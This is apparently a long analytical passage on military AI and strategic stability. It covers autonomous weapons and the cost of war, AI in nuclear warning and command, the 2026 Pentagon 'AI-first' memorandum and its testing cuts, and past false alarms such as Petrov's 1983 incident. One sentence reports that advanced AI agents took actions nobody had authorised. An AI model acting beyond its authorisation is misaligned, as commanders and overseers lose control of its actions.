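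As Rendall and colleagues pointed out, AI is harder to count than missiles. China has about 600 warheads and the United States about 3,700, yet AI Frontiers observes that China has maintained deterrence. Governments can estimate a rival's data-centre capacity, but not how well the rival's software would fight. The two sides' systems may meet for the first time in a real battle.

Some secrecy helps nuclear deterrence, which works best when each side knows roughly how many weapons the other has but not where they all are. AI weapons are often easier to locate than to assess, because a satellite may find a drone depot but can't measure the quality of the software. An opponent may therefore be tempted to destroy the drones, and may overestimate or underestimate what they can do.

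### Autonomous weapons and the political cost of war

*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) argues that autonomous weapons will make limited wars more common. The deaths of soldiers turn voters against a war, so a government that sends machines instead faces less opposition at home when it attacks. This makes invading a much weaker country easier to justify to the public. It also makes small clashes between rivals of similar strength more likely, and some of these could grow into larger wars.

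Simmons-Edler and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that autonomous weapons kill no more civilians than soldiers would, but they still expect the weapons to make war politically easier. Better machines can replace more soldiers, so this effect grows as the technology improves. The researchers also expect weaker countries, unable to kill the attacker's troops, to turn to terrorism and assassination. With fewer soldiers and journalists on the battlefield, voters and even political leaders would know less about what was happening there.

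No measurement supports the central claim. Simmons-Edler and colleagues offer it as a position, and they judged that autonomous weapons still had relatively little military importance in 2024. A proper test would compare how often governments used force before and after they acquired such weapons. It would also have to account for the possibility that governments buy them because they already expect to fight.

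One reply is that cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones already let governments attack without risking their own soldiers, so autonomy may add little. An attacker also risks more than its soldiers' lives, because a strong rival can impose sanctions, cut off trade and fire missiles at the attacker's cities. Autonomous weapons can help defenders too, which should discourage some invasions.

Clashes between machines may also be easier to stop. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. Someone who agrees with Simmons-Edler and colleagues could answer that this restraint makes it more tempting to start such clashes.

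Autonomous weapons could make clashes more frequent but less likely to escalate, so the relative size of the two effects matters. Suppose that two rivals have a 10 per cent chance of a clash each year and that 5 per cent of clashes lead to a major war, which makes the yearly risk of a major war 0.5 per cent. If autonomous weapons double the chance of a clash, that risk rises unless the share of clashes that lead to a major war falls to 2.5 per cent or less. Nobody has good estimates of either probability.

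The same trade-off affects the main remedy that Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose, deploying autonomous weapons only alongside a meaningful number of people. A government that started a war would then still risk its own people's lives. But accidents would also be more likely to kill someone, and a government finds deaths harder to overlook than a lost drone.

### The two cases on nuclear stability

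In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz gives a pessimistic case that AI could undermine nuclear stability through errors in missile warning, uncrewed nuclear weapons, faster conventional war and better tracking of hidden forces. He also gives an optimistic case that governments have strong reasons to avoid these dangers and that AI could reduce some existing ones. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that many experts see both kinds of effect.

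An enemy might hack warning software or feed it false signals. If the software seemed reliable, a state might employ fewer officers to check its alarms, and those who remained might stop questioning them. Horowitz replies optimistically that armed forces test their systems strictly and that leaders dislike anything that limits their options. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

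Keeping a human in the loop is a better safeguard against a machine that launches missiles by itself than against automation bias. An officer who approves whatever the screen shows is still a human in the loop, but if the screen is wrong, the president would be acting on the machine's mistake.

Uncrewed nuclear weapons could patrol for months because they carry no crew to feed or bring home, but in a crisis there would be nobody on board to notice that something had gone wrong. A country with few nuclear weapons might feel safer, and so have less reason to fire early, if some of them were always at sea or in the air. War on the Rocks' *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War* (2022) adds that autonomy would remove radio links that an enemy could jam. But a vehicle that can operate without a radio link may be impossible to recall.

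### Overconfidence, the trust gap and calibration

Horowitz thinks both cases could be right at different times, depending on how well people's trust in a technology matches its real performance. He describes three stages:

- **Overconfidence.** People believe the technology is better than it is. They give it tasks it can't do well and fail to look for its mistakes, so this is the stage at which automation bias is most likely.
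- **Trust gap.** Accidents and disappointments have damaged the technology's reputation, but it has kept improving. People now trust it less than they should.
- **Calibration.** Experience has brought trust and performance into line.

In the first stage, officers might believe a false warning, or a government might take chances in a crisis because it overrates its surveillance. In the second, a state might reject software that would have exposed a false warning. Horowitz cites survey research from almost a decade ago in which soldiers who needed air support preferred crewed aircraft to drones, even when both had identical capabilities.

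He expects the greatest danger when states are enthusiastic enough to put a system into service but it still has serious safety problems. Fast progress could therefore be safer than moderate progress, because it might solve the problems before many states deploy the system, and slow progress could also be safer, because it might convince them that the system was not ready. For surveillance, slower progress is safer, because better software could make hidden nuclear forces easier to find.

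Horowitz calls the model notional. Some technologies, such as DVD players, improved steadily without a period of hype. An early accident can also make an organisation abandon a technology instead of learning to use it. He also notes that slightly too much distrust may be useful in missile warning, because it encourages officers to check.

Calibration requires feedback. An air-defence crew in a war finds out within minutes whether its software was right. Officers in a nuclear warning centre can learn how often their system raises false alarms and how well it detects missile tests, but they have never seen it handle a real attack. An armed force could therefore reach calibration with its drones while remaining at an earlier stage with its nuclear warning system. Generals who have seen AI work well in conventional war may also trust it in nuclear warning, despite having much less evidence there.

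### Which states will automate their nuclear forces?

Horowitz predicts that states confident in their second strike will take fewer risks with nuclear AI. This can be tested, at least roughly, on individual countries. A state that expects to lose its weapons or leaders in the first few minutes of an attack may accept the risk of using a faster but less reliable system.

**The United States** fits the prediction fairly well. It has a large submarine force, and its senior officials have shown little enthusiasm for putting AI at the core of nuclear operations. In 2016, the general in charge of its nuclear bombers said he planned for the new B-21 to have a crew and liked having a "man in the loop". Scharre and Depp (2026) report in an interview with War on the Rocks that nuclear uses of AI are also a low priority at the Pentagon. The department is focusing on planning, intelligence analysis,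 operations and office work, although it still works on areas such as the cybersecurity of nuclear command.

But giving AI in nuclear forces a low priority is different from deciding not to use it. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former American official Chris McGuire argues that AI has to be present throughout the nuclear command system, including early warning, and that only the decision to use the weapons must stay with the president. He also recalls that Pentagon officials found it odd when he suggested in 2021 that AI be ruled out for that decision. The pledge got into the 2022 review almost because they had more important things to argue about. The United States may therefore have held back as much from lack of interest as from confidence in its submarines.

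Russia has shown more interest. It is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly operate autonomously, and Russian sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automated system for ordering retaliation. According to the introduction to the ChinaTalk interview, Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not.

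Russia is a difficult case for the prediction based on doubt about second-strike capability, because it has many missile submarines and mobile launchers and its capability looks strong from outside. Horowitz instead explains Russia's interest in uncrewed systems by its perceived weakness in conventional forces, which could make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. The prediction could still hold if Russian leaders fear American missile defences or an attack on Moscow. Putin presented the Poseidon torpedo in 2018 as part of his answer to those defences, though the software that steers it does not decide when to start a nuclear war.

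North Korea has a small arsenal and much stronger enemies, so it should be among the states most tempted to automate. Horowitz names it as a likely case, along with Pakistan, but gives no example of AI in its nuclear forces. A September 2022 North Korean law provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's nuclear command. "Automatic" could mean that officers would act on standing orders, not that a machine would launch the strike. The law therefore supports the idea that insecure states delegate in advance, but it is weak evidence of whether they will delegate to AI.

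A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese armed forces, cited by AI Frontiers, found none for AI in nuclear decisions. This counts against the prediction, which suggests that China might show more interest in automation because its arsenal is about a sixth the size of the American one. The evidence is weak, though, because a state would be unlikely to publish a request for a secret nuclear project.

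The type of government could also matter. Horowitz suggests that autocrats might favour automation because they distrust their own officers, who could refuse an order to launch. AI Frontiers argues that autocrats are the least likely to give up the decision to launch. Both can be true, since an autocrat may want a machine that always carries out the order but still refuse to let it decide whether to launch.

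Russia and North Korea are both autocracies with weaker conventional forces than their main rivals, while the United States is a democracy with stronger ones. These three cases therefore can't show whether confidence in the second strike, type of government or conventional strength determines how much authority a state gives software. It would be more informative to follow one state over time and see whether that authority grew or shrank as its nuclear forces became harder to destroy.

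### Faster conventional war and nuclear launch

Tactical AI could increase the risk of nuclear war even if every state kept AI out of its nuclear forces. If conventional war becomes much faster, a government may fear that it could lose its army or its capital before it could decide carefully whether to use nuclear weapons. It might prepare for this in peacetime by adopting launch on warning or by pre-delegating launch authority to commanders. A false alarm or a nervous officer could then start a nuclear war years later, even if the fast conventional attack never came.

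Some conventional weapons also leave less time to react to an attack. AI Frontiers puts the traditional time for verifying and answering a nuclear strike at 15 to 30 minutes, and argues that hypersonic glide weapons reduce it to less than 10. These weapons use AI-enabled guidance to manoeuvre around sensors, so defenders detect them later. A state whose satellites can detect the launch probably loses less time, although it still wouldn't know where the weapon was going. Neighbours such as India and Pakistan already have very little time, because their missiles travel such short distances.

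Horowitz counters that nuclear war plans already assume that the conventional war is going badly and that time is short, so a rapid conventional defeat would not necessarily undermine deterrence. This is reassuring only if the plans allow for a defeat as rapid as the one the government fears.

A further objection is that faster engagements do not always produce faster wars. A military analysis cited by AI Frontiers described the fighting in Iran as a "90-second war" that went on for months. Each hunt for a missile launcher was very quick, but there were always more launchers to find. A government that expects AI to bring about its defeat within hours may be planning for a war unlike those fought so far.

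### Finding mobile missiles and submarines

A nuclear state can wait because some of its forces are hard to find, but AI might make them easier to find. The United States, China and Russia were all sharply increasing their investment in finding mobile missiles by 2020, according to *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, a report published that year by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank. Drones could watch launchers for long periods, and software could combine data from many sensors quickly enough to track the launchers almost in real time. At sea, sensors in narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could report passing submarines.

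After finding a launcher, the attacker has to send its position to a weapon, and the weapon has to get there. If this takes 15 minutes and the launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour, the launcher could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where it was found, an area of about 314 square kilometres. If each weapon destroys any launcher within 3 kilometres, the attacker needs more than 11 weapons to cover the area for a single launcher. Roads and hills would restrict the launcher's movement and make the task easier. A weapon that received new directions in flight would make it easier still, but only if the tracking and communications worked until impact.

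The attacker also has to succeed everywhere at once. Even AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, which argues that the threat is serious, lists daunting requirements: the attacker would have to prevent the enemy from launching on warning, track and destroy all its submarines within minutes, and destroy its mobile launchers.

Suppose that the enemy has 100 mobile launchers and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average five would survive, and the chance of destroying all of them would be only about 0.6 per cent. Even with a 99 per cent chance for each launcher, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one survived. An attacker would have to be willing to risk losing several of its own cities.

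Submarines are even harder targets. Radio waves hardly travel through seawater, so an underwater drone that detects a submarine has trouble reporting it. Small drones also lack the power to follow a submarine for long, and they have to be quiet enough to avoid detection. British and Chinese missile submarines have to pass through known narrow waters, but Horowitz argues that even there a navy would need so many sensors that better AI would not be enough without advances in batteries and miniature electronics.

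The side that is hiding can also use AI. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes the researcher Edward Geist's argument that AI may make military deception more effective and act as a "fog of war machine". For instance, software could help design decoys that look like real launchers to an enemy's image-recognition program. An attacker would then have to find every launcher and tell the real ones from the decoys.

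Given these objections, a successful disarming strike is unlikely with current technology. They don't rule one out in the future, and Horowitz accepts that the risk would grow if AI, batteries and communications improved faster than most experts expect.

Fear of being tracked could cause trouble much sooner. A state that believes its launchers are under constant watch may send them out of their bases early in a crisis, and its rival may take this as preparation for an attack. The first state may also build more missiles to make up for those it expects to lose, and FPRI expects better tracking to feed an arms race in this way.

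### Forces with both conventional and nuclear roles

A conventional attack can also threaten nuclear forces by accident, because many states use the same equipment for conventional and nuclear missions. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) calls this entanglement and gives examples. American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and conventional missile attacks, and American stealth bombers that can carry nuclear weapons also have a conventional role against ships. Russia's Iskander system fires short-range missiles with either type of warhead, so anyone watching a launch has to guess which type the missile carries.

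Suppose one side uses AI to plan a cyberattack on satellites that guide the enemy's conventional missile defences. If the same satellites also warn of nuclear attack, the enemy loses some of its ability to detect incoming missiles and may conclude that a nuclear strike is about to follow. The attacker would then have escalated the conflict inadvertently. This entanglement of conventional and nuclear systems is much older than AI, but SIPRI expects AI to increase the danger if it makes either side believe such attacks are more likely to succeed.

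Command systems shared by conventional and nuclear forces weaken the argument that governments have already planned for conventional defeat. Horowitz acknowledges that these systems could put nuclear forces at risk in a purely conventional war. A government that is prepared to lose a conventional battle might not be prepared to lose contact with its nuclear missiles during it.

In June 2025, Ukraine used cheap drones to destroy Russian strategic bombers in Operation Spider's Web. Russia had long insisted that a conventional attack on its strategic assets could lead to a nuclear response, as Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* points out, but it did not use nuclear weapons. The essay treats the raid as an example of a wider failure of nuclear deterrence.

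The raid also fits Horowitz's view of secure retaliation. Russia still had its missile submarines and land-based missiles, so it did not have to choose between using its nuclear weapons and losing them. A state that kept most of its nuclear weapons at a few airfields would have had much less reason to wait.

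## What official strategies and budgets show about the pressure to move fast

Formal models of racing assume that a government will give up some safety to avoid coming second. In January 2026 the American government came close to announcing that it would, in a six-page memorandum titled *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. In the memorandum Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, orders the armed forces to become "AI-first", describes military AI as a race five times and concludes that "speed wins".

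### The orders in the January memorandum

Hegseth set up seven "pace-setting projects", three for fighting, two for intelligence and two for office work. One, Agent Network, develops AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. The agents are meant to help commanders with everything from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution", or finding, choosing and striking targets. The memorandum describes another project, Project Grant, in a single line, as a change in deterrence from "static postures" to "dynamic pressure". Hegseth does not explain the phrase, but a rival would probably find changing pressure harder to read than a fixed posture.

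Other orders apply across the whole department:

- The department's AI office must arrange for the newest commercial models to be ready for military use within 30 days of their public release. Buyers must treat this as a primary criterion when they choose a model.
- The same office must measure how quickly the seven projects deploy their systems, and report the figures every month.
- Officials must eliminate "blockers" to rapid fielding. Hegseth's list includes testing, certification, contracting and hiring.
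- A new Barrier Removal Board will meet monthly and can waive any requirement that does not come from a law.

The board's power could matter a great deal for autonomous weapons because Directive 3000.09, which governs their approval, is Pentagon policy, not law. In the memorandum, Hegseth neither mentions the directive nor exempts it from the board's power. The board cannot waive tests that Congress requires by law, such as the operational tests that major weapons must complete before full production.

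The memorandum cites rivalry as the reason for haste and authorizes the board to waive some tests, but it does not record any waiver.

The monthly figures may influence programme managers more than the slogans do, since people tend to work towards whatever their superiors count. Besides speed, Hegseth wants figures on how much units use AI and how it affects their missions, and projects' continued funding will depend largely on these. In the unclassified text, he does not ask for a count of errors or accidents. The mission figures should reveal software that causes units to lose battles, but probably not faults that matter only in peacetime.

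### What "imperfect alignment" might mean

The most disputed line in the memorandum is Hegseth's instruction to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment, which AI researchers usually take to mean how well a system's behavior matches what the people responsible for it want. On that reading, the department is accepting some risk that its software will act against its commanders' intentions, which could start an accidental escalation.

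"Alignment" can also mean agreement between departments in an office. Hegseth used almost the same sentence in a speech at SpaceX that month, and KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes it straight after his complaint about committees that take months or years. He may have meant only that a project should not wait until every committee agrees. Under either reading, the sentence comes without an estimate of the two risks, so it states a priority rather than the result of a calculation.

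The Navy Department has adopted the same trade-off in its own AI strategy, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. The Navy's main measure of success is the average time between collecting new data and acting on it. It plans to run language models on warships that have lost contact with headquarters. An "AI War Council" would approve wartime changes to deployment rules in advance.

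The 30-day target may also leave too little time for thorough testing. If a company releases a new model every three months and a thorough military test takes four months, a force that always uses the latest model will never use one that has completed its test. Quick automated tests could narrow the gap, and a new model may well be more reliable on average than the old one, but it could still make new kinds of mistakes. The company's own tests probably do not cover jammed sensors or an enemy trying to deceive the software. AI developers reported in 2026 that some of their most advanced agents had taken actions nobody had authorised, and 30 days may be too short to discover such behaviour in a new model.

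The one-month goal is also the same for all uses, although a month may be plenty for a program that summarises emails and far too little for one that recommends military targets.

### What had changed by late 2026

People in the department took up AI very quickly. GenAI.mil, its platform for chatbots and similar tools, had 80,000 users when it opened in December 2025 and 1.5 million daily users by June 2026, The Decoder reports. Much of this use is office work, such as drafting reports to Congress, in which an error is very unlikely to start a war. Fortune (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, on using AI to draft one in five hours instead of 200.

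Testing matters more for the risk of accidents, and the department has reduced its capacity to test. Its operational test office checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions, independently of the people who develop them. Hegseth cut the office's staff by about half in May 2025. The department then proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

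The first cut came before the January memorandum, and Hegseth justified it as a way to save money and remove duplicated work. The cut fits the claim that rivalry leads to weaker testing, but it does not prove it. The services also test their own weapons, so the number of tests may fall by less than the budget.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects for a study published in October 2026, KJZZ reports. Six had identified risks in using their systems in the field. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's 2021 principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment.

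Ten projects are too few to represent 300, some were at an early stage, and the principles are guidance rather than binding rules. The staffing figures are stronger evidence. In February 2026 the division that helps teach these principles had filled only three of its ten posts, and GAO found that the department was unlikely to fill the rest. The department agreed that it should deal with the shortage but had not done so by 22 October.

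In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, without announcing it, a revision of American targeting doctrine that bears on how quickly weapons will fire. Bloomberg journalists read the document, and NDTV published their account as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes a move from systems in which a human starts an action to systems in which AI starts it and a human monitors. It gives the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI as reasons the armed forces may need "completely autonomous systems".

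In this passage, military planners give a rival's speed as a reason to take people out of decisions, which is unusually direct evidence of the speed premium. But the passage comes from a chapter about the future, and the same doctrine warns of serious moral and legal problems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official did not say which decisions count as critical.

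Hegseth has also begun to reorganise the forces. On 30 September 2026 he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department aims to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October. A day after the announcement, the Army ordered its staff to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and other systems by fiscal year 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

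A single command could increase the risk of fielding unsafe weapons, because its staff's job would be to promote autonomous weapons. But it could also gather experience of failures that each service now keeps to itself.

### Orders to test and to keep control

The administration still requires safeguards. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, Trump tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". He also orders them to test AI systems and make sure they are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Unlike Hegseth in January, he defines his terms. Controllability, for instance, is the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. A system that was badly misaligned in the technical sense would have trouble meeting these standards.

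Trump gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. It is unclear whether the department met that deadline. The order calls for "deliberate adoption" and respect for the chain of command, and it does not require a weaker directive. An update could tighten or loosen the rules.

A week after the order, Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth to object to the short deadline. He feared it would lead to more friendly-fire and civilian deaths. He also pointed out that an enemy could deliberately cause such an incident by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded too soon, so that an angry ally would close its bases to American forces. A weakness that testers missed would then be useful to the enemy even if the weapon performed well in battle.

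Some rules issued after the January memorandum are cautious. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September. Developers must treat AI-written code as unverified and put it through much the same review and security tests as human-written code. A human must approve any AI-written change to a safety-critical part of a program. The effect of such rules depends largely on whether the Barrier Removal Board waives them and whether enough testers remain to apply them.

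### The cost of delay

The department has a serious argument for moving fast, which is that a weapon can't protect anyone while it is still being tested. The drone strike that killed three American soldiers in January 2024 shows that a gap in a base's defences can be deadly. Trump's June order also says that AI can make strikes more precise and so spare civilians.

In his September 2026 counter-drone memo, Hegseth applies this argument to individual approvals. ExecutiveGov reports that officials must sign an explanation if they reject a request to use a counter-drone system, and must accept other services' test results where these apply. If tests indicate a low or manageable risk, officials are to grant interim approval while the paperwork continues. Refusing a request now takes more effort than before, but approval still requires test results.

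Suppose that drones attack a base once a month and kill an average of two people each time, and that a new automated defence would reduce this to 0.5. Another six months of testing would then lead to nine more deaths on average. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the department would use that time to find and fix a fault that would otherwise cause the system to shoot down an airliner carrying 150 people, testing would save 15 lives on average, so the department should wait. If the chance is 5 per cent, testing would save only 7.5, and the department should field the system at once.

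Whether slowness is the greater risk depends on the chance of a serious fault, which nobody knows well before the tests. Adopting a general rule that it is means deciding before anyone has looked at the particular weapon. The rule is easier to justify for a drone defence system at a remote base than for one beside a busy airport.

Hegseth also wants units to try AI in the field and report back "within days not years". Units that use a system every day will soon notice its common faults, but this kind of testing is a poor way to find a fault that appears only in a crisis with another major power.

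If an automated weapon's mistake starts a war, people in other countries will also die, not just those at the base. A department that counts only its own losses will therefore test less than it should.

### Chinese and Russian statements

Hegseth and Trump both refer to what rivals are doing. In the June order, Trump claims that competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but gives no evidence in the public text. Rivals' own publications about themselves are more guarded.

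In its 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government wrote that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon" and that its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army, still lagged far behind the world's leading militaries. It listed technological surprise among the risks to China's security. Hegseth wants to build on a lead and Chinese leaders wanted to close a gap, but both used the comparison with other militaries as a reason to modernise, as one would expect in a security dilemma.

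China took a different tone in a 2021 position paper for United Nations talks. It called on states, especially major powers, to develop military AI prudently and not to seek absolute military advantage. It also warned of strategic miscalculation. The paper was for a foreign audience, and a country that believes it is behind has an interest in asking the leader to slow down.

Procurement records help check such statements. Researchers at Georgetown University examined thousands of public requests from the Chinese armed forces, and The Decoder reports that these cover uncrewed combat vehicles, ship tracking, target acquisition and disinformation with deepfakes. China is therefore pursuing many of the same uses as the United States. The requests do not show how long China tests the systems or whether it has shortened any tests.

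In 2017, President Putin told students that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and added that Russia would share its knowledge if it came to lead. The national AI strategy he approved in 2019 is mainly about the economy and public services. At the United Nations, Russian diplomats have accepted the need for human control over weapons but insisted that each state should decide what form that control takes. This position leaves Russia free to automate a great deal.

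The war in Ukraine seems to have shaped Russian drone policy more than any AI strategy has. In December 2024 the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, announced plans for a separate military branch for uncrewed systems, after nearly three years in which drones had killed large numbers of Russian troops. A state suffering such losses would probably rush its drones into service even without a rival in AI research.

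American officials publish orders and auditors' reports that have no public equivalent in China or Russia, so the evidence of haste is bound to look strongest for the United States. These texts therefore cannot show which country is the most reckless. Chinese and Russian planners can also read Hegseth's memorandum, and if they believe it, they have a reason to hurry whether or not the Pentagon ever waives a test.

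### Whether there is an AI arms race

Hegseth uses the phrase "AI arms race" in the memorandum without arguing for it. Paul Scharre of CNAS disputed the phrase in a 2021 article, *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. He argued that scholars usually reserve the term for rivals that increase their military spending or forces unusually fast in response to each other, and that spending on military AI was far too small to qualify. He still thought competition could lead states to neglect safety. More recently, he has described an "adoption competition", in which rivals have access to similar technology and whoever uses it best has the advantage. He has also said that AI makes up roughly 1 per cent of the American defence budget.

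Budget figures are consistent with this, though they depend on what counts as AI. For the 2026 fiscal year the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, about 1.4 per cent of a total request of around $960 billion. Most of that was for drones, boats and vehicles, with only a little over $1 billion for software, but the figure leaves out AI used in intelligence and office work. GovWin's *Federal AI Investments in the FY 2027 Budget Request* found that the next federal request maintained or expanded AI spending in several areas, which is too vague to show unusually fast growth.

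Spending is also a poor measure of the pressure to move fast. Private companies pay for most of the development of the models that armed forces now use, and Hegseth plans to draw on what he calls "hundreds of billions" in private investment. This lets the department change how it fights without a large budget of its own. Because cutting tests saves money, a race to the bottom on safety could lower military spending.

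The adoption view fits the 2026 documents better than the arms race view does. Hegseth's targets mainly concern how soon the forces receive new models and how much they use them. In January he also gave every service, combatant command and defence agency 30 days to name at least three projects that would follow the seven main ones. FPRI (2026) calls this "forced replication" and regards it as the way to spread AI throughout the department.

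If the competition is over adoption, a government has less reason to rush than the word "race" suggests. A rival that fields a system six months earlier gains little if the system is unreliable or soldiers do not trust it. The competition also has no fixed end, so a state that falls behind can catch up by copying what works. But a minister who believes their country is in a race may cut tests anyway, and the January memorandum is good evidence that the American defence secretary believes this.

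### Counting accidents

Official documents are good evidence of what leaders want and what they have told their staff to do. They cannot show whether faster fielding has caused more accidents, because that requires knowing how many accidents occur per mission. Ten malfunctions in 1,000 missions would be alarming, but ten in a million might be a better record than that of human crews.

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a way to collect part of this information in its draft of the annual defence bill. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft would create a central record of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would also write the review under Directive 3000.09 into law, so the Barrier Removal Board could not waive it. The test office facing a two-thirds budget cut would have to check that autonomous weapons work against an enemy who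 adapts.

A record of failures would give only the number of accidents. The monthly figures that Hegseth ordered in January could provide the number of uses, if the department were willing to combine the two.

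## Past accidents with automated warning and air defence systems

Investigators have reconstructed some accidents with automated missile warning and air defence systems almost second by second. The stock market is another useful case, because trading programs react to each other faster than people can follow.

### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of a bunker south of Moscow that monitored Oko, the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. Tensions were high. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) notes that the United States was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in Europe. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people.

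The system reported one American missile launch and then four more. According to RFE/RL, Petrov's orders were to pass the warning up the chain of command. He spent about five minutes trying to make sense of it, put the odds that it was real at 50-50 and reported a false alarm. Shipler (2022) quotes his main reason, that people who start a war "don't start it with only five missiles".

Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that he distrusted the satellites and that ground radar showed nothing. The radar result was limited evidence, because ground radar would not have picked up real missiles until some minutes later. His distrust of the satellites was better founded. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) reports that the satellite system, Oko, had gone on combat duty only the year before and had a long record of malfunctions. Of the first 13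 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. Eleven early satellites blew up because each carried a self-destruct charge that went off if the satellite lost contact with the ground.

Sunlight caused the alarm. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that American satellites looked straight down at the Earth, while Soviet ones watched its edge, where fewer natural events would look like missiles. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun could line up with the satellite and the American missile fields so that clouds reflected sunlight towards the satellite, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. The viewing angle was meant to keep out sunlight but let in far more of it, and Oko's software could not handle the reflections.

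Oko did not use machine learning, but it failed much as a system does under distribution shift, because its engineers had not planned for this kind of sunlight. The next year the Soviet Union apparently began cross-checking warnings with a satellite in a different orbit, which was unlikely to pick up the same reflections.

Experts disagree about how close the alarm came to causing a war. Horowitz writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the system. Podvig gives reasons to doubt this. Soviet planners gave the system a rather limited role in nuclear operations and wanted it mainly to detect an attack large enough to threaten their ability to retaliate, which five missiles could not do. Petrov could not launch anything himself, so several senior people would also have had to believe the warning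 and act on it.

The false alarm came in the autumn of 1983, which Podvig (2025) names as a particularly tense period when such an error carried more risk. By his own account, Petrov was no more than 50 per cent sure that the alarm was false. A leader who shared his doubts and had a 33 per cent threshold for striking first would have attacked under the threshold formula.

### Perimeter

Soviet leaders also had to plan for decapitation, a real attack that killed them before they could respond. They worried in particular that the Pershing II missile could reach Moscow from West Germany in about ten minutes, although American officials said it lacked the range. Perimeter was meant to guarantee retaliation even if nobody in Moscow survived to order it.

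Horowitz gives the sequence that most accounts describe:

1. The system detects a nuclear attack.
2. It notifies the General Staff, the high command of the Soviet armed forces, and waits for a response.
3. If no response comes, it transfers launch authority to local commanders.
4. It fires communication rockets, which broadcast the order to launch a nuclear strike on the United States.

Experts disagree about how the system worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on nuclear communications, described a less automatic version. In his account, the high command had to switch the system on during a crisis, sensors then had to register nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and contact with the leadership had to fail. A few officers in a protected bunker would still have to decide whether to fire the rockets.

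These details affect the risk of accidental war. The 1983 alarm could not have triggered the system Yarynich described, because the satellites reported launches and there were no explosions for its sensors to detect. A version that acted on satellite warnings alone might have started its sequence and then depended on someone at the General Staff to answer.

Perimeter may have made a mistaken launch less likely because, like secure missile submarines, it gave Soviet leaders less reason to launch on warning. But it also meant that a handful of isolated officers with very little information might have had to decide whether to start a nuclear exchange. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so the system could reassure Soviet leaders but could not deter the United States from trying a decapitating strike.

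The United States automated less of the process. Horowitz notes that a person had to activate the US system for sending launch orders, but the system then delivered the order to dispersed commanders automatically. In both countries, the most automated part was sending the order, which is much easier to make reliable than judging whether an attack has begun.

### The *Vincennes* and Iran Air Flight 655

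On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a radar and weapon system that can track many aircraft at once. Aegis recorded its data, so the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) could compare what the system measured with what the crew told the captain.

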